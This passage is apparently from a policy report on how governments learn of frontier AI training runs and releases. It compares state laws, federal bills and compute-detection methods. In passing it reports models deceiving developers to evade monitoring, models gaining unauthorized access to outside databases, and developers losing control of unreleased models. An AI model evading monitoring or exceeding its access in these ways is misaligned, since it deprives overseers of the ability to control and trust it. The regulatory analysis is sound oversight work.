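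But this defence applies only to harmless models above a threshold, and does not address capable models below it, such as DeepSeek-V3. Lowering the threshold to 3 × 10^24 would have covered DeepSeek-V3, along with many less capable models. The EU's power to designate a model below the threshold is a better answer, although the Commission may not learn of the model until its release.

Governments can also revise their thresholds. BIS intended to update its figures as technology changed, the Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold, and the Senate bill would have had Commerce recommend changes to Congress at least every two years. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, while cheaper computation is a reason to raise it, because more models will exceed it.

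The number of models above each threshold has grown quickly. In September 2024, BIS thought 10^26 exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Fewer companies would give notice, because one company can train many models, but an office staffed to read reports from 15 companies might still struggle to keep up.

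Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold, which would cover any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. That would keep the workload stable, but developers could apply the test only if they knew the size of the largest run, which a competitor may be keeping secret. The agency would have to publish a figure and update it regularly. As the largest runs grew, the threshold would also stop covering models with older levels of capability, even if those models were still dangerous.

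In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggest regulating companies instead of models. A law could cover any developer that spends more than a certain amount on AI research and development each year. This would avoid many arguments about which operations belong to which model, and it would include companies whose most important work is in reinforcement learning or new algorithms.

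Suppose the spending threshold were $1 billion a year. A company spending $3 billion might train ten models with 8 × 10^25 operations each. The spending test would cover this company, but the compute threshold would not, because no model would cross 10^26 operations even though the ten together would use eight times that amount. A smaller company might spend $300 million in a year, more than half of it on renting chips for one run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Only the compute threshold would cover that company.

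Another advantage of a spending test is that accountants already measure spending and auditors can check it. Companies could try to divide their spending among affiliates, so a law would have to count related companies together, as CFIUS does with related investors. The law would also have to specify whether a company above the threshold must give notice when it starts a large run, when a model's abilities increase greatly, or when staff first use the model.

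The two tests could therefore trigger different duties. Companies that spend enough could have to report regularly on their plans, and any developer, however small, could have to give specific notice of a planned run above a compute threshold set for unusually large runs. California's 2025 law on frontier AI instead reserves its heaviest duties for developers that meet both a compute test and a revenue test, so a developer that falls below either threshold avoids them.

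A small company that distils a competitor's model would fall below both thresholds, because it spends little and uses little computation. Officials would probably first hear of its model when the company released it, or when the competitor noticed the copying and complained.

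## Duties to notify releases, internal use and incidents

Most American law on large AI models starts to apply when a developer releases one. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to publish or report certain information when they release a model or when an incident occurs. The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements and, once, on a demand for an export licence. Congress is considering several bills.

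### California's first year

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as large and have more duties.

Most of these duties concern publication. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Any frontier developer that releases a new model must publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses and restrictions, and a large developer must include a summary of its risk assessments. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging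 consensus around publishing safety frameworks. The transparency report isn't due until the model's release, so officials may see it no earlier than the public does.

Developers must send two kinds of information only to the state, through the Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, a large developer must send a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. It can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing. Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

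Only large developers can be fined, up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no penalty if they don't.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a federal draft, notes that the state definitions of an incident require actual harm. In California, the theft of model weights or a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. But a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without hurting anyone, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

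A developer does not have to tell California if an intruder copies the weights of a new model but nobody is hurt, although this is probably when a government would most want to know. By the time someone uses the stolen model to cause harm, the state can do little about the theft.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) report that in the year after California passed SB 53, models found and exploited unknown software flaws, and some gained unauthorized access to outside databases. In *Trust but Verify*, their Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement such laws, they say they expect these incidents to become more frequent and more serious. They call SB 53 a critical first step, but conclude that California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

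A model that broke into a database without injuring anyone would often fall outside California's definition. Singer and colleagues explain that the law is meant to produce evidence for later policy, but if developers report only the incidents that hurt people, legislators will learn little about near misses. The study also lists unsettled questions about which companies to cover and how officials should sort the reports they receive. The state's first anonymised summary of incidents is due from January 2027.

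### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, with the same thresholds for compute and revenue and similar duties to publish. But developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and they report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

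New York also requires large developers to register with the office by filing a statement that identifies the company and its main owners. Officials therefore learn who is developing large models in the state, but not when the next training run will start.

Singer and colleagues trace Illinois's SB 315 and New York's law to SB 53. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) groups the three as frontier developer laws that a federal statute might override.

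A company that operates in both California and New York will probably work to New York's deadline everywhere, because a report on the tenth day would meet California's deadline but miss New York's. Under such a short deadline, the first report will often be incomplete. After three days, a developer may know that a model accessed a system it should not have, but not how it did so or what it copied. Officials will therefore need a way to ask for more information.

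### The federal voluntary route

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, provides for government access to new frontier models up to 30 days before release. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the reviews as voluntary, and the order disclaims mandatory licensing. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave agencies access for only two days would be within the order's terms.

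A framework for these reviews followed, but the government kept it secret, so outsiders can't check which models it covers, what developers hand over or what happens if an agency finds a danger. CFIUS also keeps individual filings confidential, but it publishes its rules, so an investor can work out in advance what to file and what the answer will mean.

ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders in September 2026, arguing that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding standards. They complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and asked for independent evaluation before internal as well as external deployment.

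Two weeks later, companies and the President signed the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments. In December the administration set dates for carrying it out. Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also reports the deadline for hiring auditors.

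An auditor inside a company can learn about a model that no official has heard of. But hiring an auditor counts as notifying the government only if the auditor's terms require it to pass on what it finds.

### Eighteen days in June

In June 2026, the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models. Both models then went offline worldwide, including for Americans, for about 18 days.

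A demand about foreigners could affect everyone because of how export rules define a foreign person. The term covers roughly anyone who is not an American citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee, wherever they are, so it includes a visiting student in Boston. A service that identifies customers only by email address and credit card can't reliably tell that student from a citizen, so closing the service to everyone was probably the only quick way to comply.

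One reading is that voluntary notice had failed. If agencies had examined the models before release and settled their concerns with the company, they would not have needed to interrupt a service that customers already relied on. A compulsory notice with a fixed period for questions would have moved the dispute to before release, when a delay would have done much less harm.

The opposite reading is that existing powers were enough. A single letter took two of the world's most advanced models out of use, without a new statute, a new agency or a filing system. Hashim (2026) lends this reading some support. He wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft bill Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now, which assumes that the government already has some power to do so.

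Which reading is right depends partly on when officials could have discovered what worried them. If tests would have revealed it, earlier access could have prevented the shutdown, but if it came from how people used the models after release, advance notice would not have helped much.

The second reading also holds only if officials know which model to write about. These two were publicly known because they were on sale. A model that only a developer's own staff use can be just as capable, but Commerce can't require a licence for it until it learns that the model exists. Even then, a licence requirement for foreign persons would leave American employees free to use the model. The episode shows that the government can stop a public service quickly, but it is weak evidence that the government doesn't need developers to notify it.

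It may also have changed what "voluntary" means. A developer that has watched a competitor lose 18 days of business has a strong reason to offer agencies early access to its models. Hashim and colleagues describe a Senate bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". Before 2018, investors filed voluntarily with CFIUS for a similar reason, but they got safe harbor in return. Under a secret framework, a developer's customers can't tell whether a model that agencies have examined is protected from a later letter.

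### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. On 23 July, they and four other members from both parties introduced its core as a separate bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

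| Tier | Who is in it | What it must tell |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report at release, and incident reports to Commerce |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Registration, and regular summaries of the risks of internal use |
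| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over three years | Reports to Commerce by a licensed outside assessor, at least every six months |

The count of operations includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, so a developer could not stay below the threshold by treating them as separate runs, which BIS's 2024 proposal might have allowed. The text lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, so they could not extend coverage to smaller models if training became more efficient.

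The spending test resembles the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested, but the bill combines it with compute and revenue instead of using it alone. Suppose a start-up has raised $3 billion, spent $2 billion of it on AI development and sold almost nothing because it uses its models only for its own research. It has too little revenue to count as large, so it would not have to register or send summaries about internal use, even though internal use is most of what it does.

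### Registration without a training plan

Registration is the only duty in the July text that could give officials information before training begins. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. Commerce would publish a list of the companies that had filed.

The statement would identify the company, its offices and three people to contact. A privately held company would also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. The statement would not have to describe the company's models, chips or training plans.

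The ownership list might be more useful to the Treasury than to officials who work on AI. It would include a foreign investor with 8% of a private developer, which could help the team that looks for unreported deals. But it would miss an investor with 4% and an observer's seat on the board, even though the Treasury's examples of compulsory filing include stakes of that kind.

New developers would also have time to train a model before registering, because the deadline is 90 days after a company first qualifies as large. The run described earlier starts on 1 May and finishes on 13 June. If the company qualifies on the day the run starts, its statement is due on 30 July, nearly seven weeks after training ends.

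The fine for not registering is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. A company that has spent $1 billion over three years averages about $333 million a year, so the fine would add roughly 1% to its costs. The text also lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction, which is a more serious threat because an unregistered company would have no right to develop frontier models.

### Reports at release

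Like California's law, the July text requires a frontier developer to publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report covers the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of any catastrophic risk assessment. Publishing a model's weights can also count as a substantial modification, in which case a developer that had offered the model only through its own service would have to report again.

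The government would get somewhat more information than the public. A developer could remove trade secrets or security details from the published report, but would have to send Commerce the complete version. If it released a model confidentially for security reasons, it could delay publication by sending the report to Commerce instead. Commerce would not get the report before the day of release in either case.

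A developer that wants to delay notice could use two gaps in the text. First, giving a model to another company mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment, so partners could use an unreported model for months as long as testing remained the main purpose. Second, the text defines a substantial modification as a change in how a model is deployed. If more training made a model much better at finding software flaws but customers used it as before, the developer might argue that this was not a substantial modification. Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria that could settle this.

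Publishing a report 30 days late could lead to a penalty of up to $30 million, because the maximum of $1 million applies to each day. In California, the same delay would presumably count as one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million.

### Internal use and incidents

Large developers would send Commerce a summary of the catastrophic risks of their internal use every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the department. California lets the developer choose a different schedule on its own. The July text would also require a summary of "an assessment", while California requires a summary of "any assessment", so a company that had done no assessment might have nothing to send California but would have to do one for Commerce.

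The incident rules go further than the states'. They would cover any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt. The June draft had already dropped the harm requirement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but it did not cover models deceiving their developers. The July text covers such deception if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

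The developer would have 72 hours to report an incident to Commerce, starting when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. State attorneys general could ask for copies of the reports to Commerce. In the case of the copied weights, Commerce would learn of the theft within three days of the developer realising it had happened, but California might never hear of it.

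The public could report incidents too. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill offers no protection to whistleblowers who report this way. An engineer who knows their company has hidden an incident would risk being fired for reporting it.

Commerce would also get information about the very large developers from the outside assessor, which would send its reports to the department and the developer at the same time so that the company could not hold back a bad one. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, an assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, initially for up to 45 days.

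### Who would read the reports

The July text requires a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review every report that a developer sends. But *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, found that the bill creates this position only through a definition and has no section that sets up an office. The June draft had authorised $100 million a year for three years and allowed higher pay for technical experts. The July bill omits both provisions and does not mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce body that tests AI models.

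The bill would let Commerce charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of the register, so funding for engineers to read the incident reports would have to come from elsewhere. CFIUS agencies had similar worries about compulsory filing in 2018. There are far fewer AI developers than foreign investors, but judging a report about a model that deceived its monitors takes more skill than judging most share purchases.

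### What the November revision changed

Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three main bills before Congress because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte was not formally a sponsor.

The revised bill would also no longer override stronger state laws. The July version would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks, and its sponsors named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Under the new version, a developer might report the same incident to Commerce, New York and California, in three formats and under different definitions.

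Representative Nathaniel Moran has introduced a narrower bill that covers only reporting. It would require developers of the most advanced models to tell Commerce about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. A duty to report capabilities could give officials earlier warning, because a developer may find in testing that a model can help design a weapon long before anyone tries to use it that way. But the duty would also give developers a reason not to test for capabilities they would rather not report, unless the law required the tests.

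### Approval and testing

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A separate duty to notify would be almost unnecessary, because a company applying for approval would have to tell the government what it wants to release. A developer that never applied would have no right to release its model, which is a heavier penalty than the fine it might face under the FRONTIER Act for failing to publish a report.

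This gives officials strong control over release but does not by itself reveal a model that the developer keeps for its own use. A company worried about refusal could delay its application and use the model to speed up its own research in the meantime.

The SAFE AI Act addresses that problem more directly. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft soon afterwards. Hashim and colleagues explain that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment, while the other two bills rely on independent organisations. An on-site evaluator may hear about a new model before the company files a notice, though the company would still have to give the evaluator access to the right meetings and machines.

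*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists incident reporting and civil penalties among the bill's other requirements, along with emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stronger rules.

The draft could also give officials information before training starts. It would let CAISI require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development, such as chips or computing time. To enforce a limit on inputs, CAISI would need to know how much a company planned to use and had used. Requiring notice of each large training run would be one way to get that information.

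The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, developers could put models into internal use without the testing it requires until July 2028. During that period the Secretary could halt a dangerous model but would have no regular way to learn of one.

### OpenAI's deadline for the evaluator

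OpenAI proposed in a June 2026 blueprint that developers submit frontier models for evaluation before releasing them, but be allowed to release them anyway if the evaluator misses its deadline. The deadline protects a company from waiting indefinitely for an overworked agency and gives the agency a reason to work quickly.

But it also makes the safeguard weakest when officials are busiest. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement binds only as far as CAISI can carry it out, so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute also questions the plan to build a market of private assessors from nothing. It suggests that the government could do the work faster and more independently, since there are only about five frontier developers.

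A government shutdown could also delay an answer. CFIUS's deadlines pause when funding lapses, but if OpenAI's deadlines kept running, a developer could release a model while nobody was at work to examine it. An evaluation law could treat a missed deadline as CFIUS treats an inconclusive declaration, letting the model go on sale while the government keeps the power to restrict it later.

The blueprint relies on liability for severe harms as a backstop, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that the blueprint states this only as a single principle. A developer deciding whether to submit a model late would want to know who could sue it and for what.

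### One model under each scheme

Suppose the run that starts on 1 May and ends on 13 June produces a model that the developer's staff begin to use on 20 June. The developer releases the model on 1 September, after 73 days of internal use. The developer counts as large under every law and registered some time ago.

Before 1 May, New York's law and the FRONTIER Act would have required the company to tell officials that it existed and who owned it, but nothing about this run. BIS's abandoned proposal and, on one reading, the EU's AI Act are the schemes that call for notice of a run before it begins.

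The SAFE AI Act would involve the government before 20 June. California and the FRONTIER Act would cover the internal use later, through quarterly summaries. If the company had sent its last summary on 15 June, the next would be due on 15 September, two weeks after release.

Under Executive Order 14409, agencies might get access from 2 August, when the company's staff had already been using the model for 43 days. The MONITOR Act would require approval before 1 September. Neither provision would cover a model that the company never released.

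The table groups the main duties by the stage at which they apply. The FRONTIER entries follow the July text.

| Stage | Scheme | Who is told | Deadline | Consequence of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before or during training | FRONTIER Act registration, without details of the run | Commerce | 90 days after first qualifying as large, then yearly | $10,000 a day, or an injunction |
| Internal use | California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | Up to $1 million |
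| Internal use | FRONTIER Act | Commerce | Every three months, or as agreed | Up to $1 million a day |
| Internal use | SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators | Before internal deployment | Civil penalties |
| Release | California's SB 53 | The public | At or before release | Up to $1 million for large developers |
| Release | Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release | None under the order |
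| Release | FRONTIER Act | The public, with a complete copy to Commerce if anything is removed | At or before release | Up to $1 million a day |
| Release | MONITOR Act | Commerce | Before release | No right to release the model |
| Release | OpenAI's blueprint | The evaluator | Before release | Possible liability for severe harm |
| Incident | California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Up to $1 million for large developers |
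| Incident | New York's RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Incident | FRONTIER Act | Commerce | 72 hours | Up to $1 million a day |

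## Finding training runs and models that were not reported

A team that looked for unreported training runs, as the Treasury's team looks for unreported foreign investments, would have to establish three facts before accusing a developer of failing to give notice: that a large enough cluster exists, that it was training a single model, and that the training used more operations than the threshold. Researchers outside government have become fairly good at finding clusters, but they can rarely tell what a cluster is doing.

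### Finding the clusters

The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Satellite images can therefore show a cluster under construction many months before anyone trains a model on it.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group builds its public database of these sites. Researchers start with news, company announcements and earlier finds, then search satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They count the cooling units and fans to estimate how much heat a building can remove, and from that how much power its computers can draw. They then work out which chips the owner probably installed and convert the power into computing capacity, usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's speed.

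Local permits provide a separate check. Most data centers need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often gives their number and size before construction starts. But companies sometimes change their plans later, and some local governments don't put permits online.

Epoch AI calculates that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. At a Google building in Omaha, counting the fans led to an estimate of 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. But when researchers mistook one type of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, their estimate was 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

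Coverage is a bigger problem than accuracy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a database that began with 13 American sites and about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46%, though the true share could plausibly be from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI acknowledges that it misses many sites below 100 megawatts, and some of those are large enough for a training run of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the company's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 170 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. At the same ratio, a 100-megawatt site would have about 48,000 H100-equivalents. If training used 40% of their peak speed, they could complete such a run in about a month.

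Chip sales records could fill some of the gaps, because a few companies design nearly all AI chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* describes a sales database covering Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The database's figures come from financial reports and analysts' estimates, because the companies often don't publish exact sales. A government could demand the invoices, which would show who bought the chips and roughly when, but not necessarily where the chips are now or who is using them.

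### Telling what a cluster is doing

A finished data center looks the same from above whether it is training one large model, training dozens of small ones, or running existing models for customers (inference). Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it or how much of it each company uses.

A large training run can also take a cluster very little time. Epoch AI puts Horinger's capacity at 7% of that of the largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If all of them worked on one model at 40% of peak speed, they would pass 10^26 operations in about 30 hours. A satellite that photographed the site weekly could miss the run, and a photograph taken during it would show the same rooftop fans as at any other time.

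Electricity meters would reveal more than photographs because they show whether the machines are busy. Epoch AI reports that these data centers typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average. A long training run tends to use power steadily, while the power used to serve customers rises and falls with demand during the day. But a steady load is weak evidence of a single training run, because many data centers train models and serve customers at the same time, and a company may fill quiet hours with other jobs.

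Proposals for much stricter monitoring show how difficult this is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Inspectors would first have to find out whether chips were doing training or inference, and Scher and colleagues assume this would initially require continuous physical access to the chips. They hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later replace some inspections, but engineers would still have to develop these mechanisms.

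*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a less intrusive check that Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. An auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use.

Random checks need surprisingly few chips. If a fraction f of the chips is secretly busy and the auditor tests n of them, the chance of missing them all is

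(1 − f)^n

If 10% of the chips are secretly busy, testing 44 gives a 99% chance of finding at least one, but if only 1% are, the auditor needs to test 459. The test works only if the owner has said the chips are idle. The owner of a commercial data center will more often say they are busy serving customers, and the auditor should then expect late answers even if the owner is telling the truth.

### Cloud customers' records

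Cloud companies know who is renting their chips. That matters because OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from such companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* points out that providers already track how much computing each customer uses for ordinary billing. Providers could also monitor what customers run. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) notes that they generally say they don't, partly to protect customers' privacy.

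Bills are most useful for ruling out a large run. An H100 can do at most about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at 8-bit precision, which developers use for most of the largest runs. Reaching 10^26 operations therefore takes at least 14 million H100-hours, and about 35 million at 40% of peak speed. A customer who owns no chips and has bought fewer than 14 million H100-hours from all providers can't have crossed the threshold. Buying more doesn't prove that a customer crossed it, because the hours may have gone to inference.

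In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have used these records. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would also have had to report any transaction they knew could result in a foreign person training a large AI model with potentially harmful capabilities, according to Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024). Awareness of a high probability would have counted as knowledge, and officials could have inferred knowledge from willful blindness. If a foreign customer rented 20,000 chips for two months, the provider might have had to report the transaction based on the bill alone.

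BIS does not seem to have taken the rule any further. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no step after the comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, using text collected in March 2025, still classed it as a proposal. By then President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, the source of the duty to report foreign customers' training. The rule would not have covered American customers, so it could not have revealed an unreported run by an American developer.

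The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, but would not require them to (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)). Each provider would therefore decide whether to report a paying customer, possibly a very large one.

BIS took a different approach in November 2026, using its existing power over the chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing capacity to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Since 2009 BIS had held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's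 Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) reports that the House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill that would let BIS control remote access, but Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) describes it as still moving through Congress at the end of July.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as a "total processing performance" of 12 million. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would take more than five years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers customers far smaller than a frontier developer. The limit also applies to the capacity a customer can use, which a provider can read from a contract, rather than to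 the operations the customer has performed.

Licence applications should give BIS a better picture of which Chinese companies rent chips abroad, but they will not show whether a customer trained a large model. The rule also formally removed 4E091, the unenforced control on model weights, so foreign investors in AI developers no longer need to worry that it requires them to file with CFIUS.

### Adding up the operations

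Suppose officials know that a site has 80,000 H100-equivalents and that its owner trained a model there for 30 days. If the training used every chip at 40% of peak speed, the run took about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. The table applies Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 to that figure and varies the share of the chips used.

| Share of chips used for the model | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
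|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| Half | 0.6 × 10^26 | 0.8 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| A quarter | 0.3 × 10^26 | 0.4 × 10^26 | 0.6 × 10^26 |

Uncertainty about the size of the cluster matters less here than uncertainty about what share of it did the training, which photographs can't show. The 40% is also an assumption, and the real figure depends on the developer's software. Better satellite images would narrow the estimate in each row of the table, but officials still wouldn't know which row applied.

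If a run uses several data centers, officials have to add up the work at all of them, and each site may look too small on its own. BIS's November rule counts linked data centers together, but somebody still has to know they are linked. Belfield, who thinks large runs are easy to detect, accepts that advances in training across distant sites would weaken his case.

Training that is spread over time causes a similar problem. A developer may finish the initial run in March, then spend the summer on reinforcement learning with different chips. An observer who saw only the first run would count too few operations. When DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, Huawei announced that its chips would support the model, and Reuters later reported that Huawei chips had done some of the training. Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that "training"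 covers several stages and that Huawei's statement did not specify which ones used its chips.

When a developer trains a model on chips hosted abroad, the evidence of the run is in a different country from the developer. Tan reports that the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. Each B200 can do about 4.5 × 10^15 operations a second at 8-bit precision, so 15,000 of them running at 40% of peak speed could perform 10^26 operations in about six weeks. The permits, power bills and customer records for that run would all be in Japan. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* estimates that the computing power China reportedly rents abroad could increase the country's total by at least 60% in 2026.

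### Working back from a released model

Once a developer releases a model, outsiders can estimate its training computation from the model itself. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can count the parameters exactly, but the amount of training data is harder to establish. A 200-billion-parameter model would have used 6 × 10^24 operations if trained on 5 trillion tokens, and 2.4 × 10^25 if trained on 20 trillion. Only the larger figure is above the EU's threshold, and outsiders can't tell from the weights alone which figure is right.

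Developers of closed models often publish neither number. Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 3,200 AI systems, but Scher and colleagues, who use its data, caution that confident compute estimates exist for only some models.

When a developer has published more, outsiders can check whether its figures are consistent. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours. Dividing the earlier estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 operations by that time gives about 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip. That is a third of the chip's peak speed at 16-bit precision, which is normal for a large run. A result above the peak would have meant that at least one of the published numbers was wrong.

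This check can't reveal training that the developer left out. Evidence about hardware helps a little, since a company's chips limit how much training it could have done. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Financial Times report that High-Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022. But all these estimates come after the release, too late for officials to ask about security during training.

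### Employees and intelligence agencies

An engineer who worked on a run may know its size to within a few percent, and can report it while the run is still going on. No outside source is nearly as accurate or timely. Scher and colleagues mention whistleblowers only in passing, as one way to find hidden chips.

An employee can report a missing notice as a breach only if the law requires that notice. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But California does not require notice of a training run, so an engineer who reported only that one had taken place would not be reporting a breach. In the EU, failing to notify the Commission of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is a breach, and in November 2025 the Commission's AI Office opened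 a confidential channel for reports about the AI Act.

Even a protected employee who works on one part of a model may not know how much compute the whole model took to train, or whether the legal department has already sent a notice. Tips will arrive irregularly, and loyal staff may send none.

Intelligence agencies are more useful for finding runs by foreign companies. Tan explains that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners outside the country. He suggests that Chinese companies probably prefer data centers in third countries for this reason, so the agencies may get the least information about the customers they are most interested in. This collection power is aimed at foreigners abroad, so it is unsuitable for checking whether an American developer has reported its own run.

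### Compared with finding an investment

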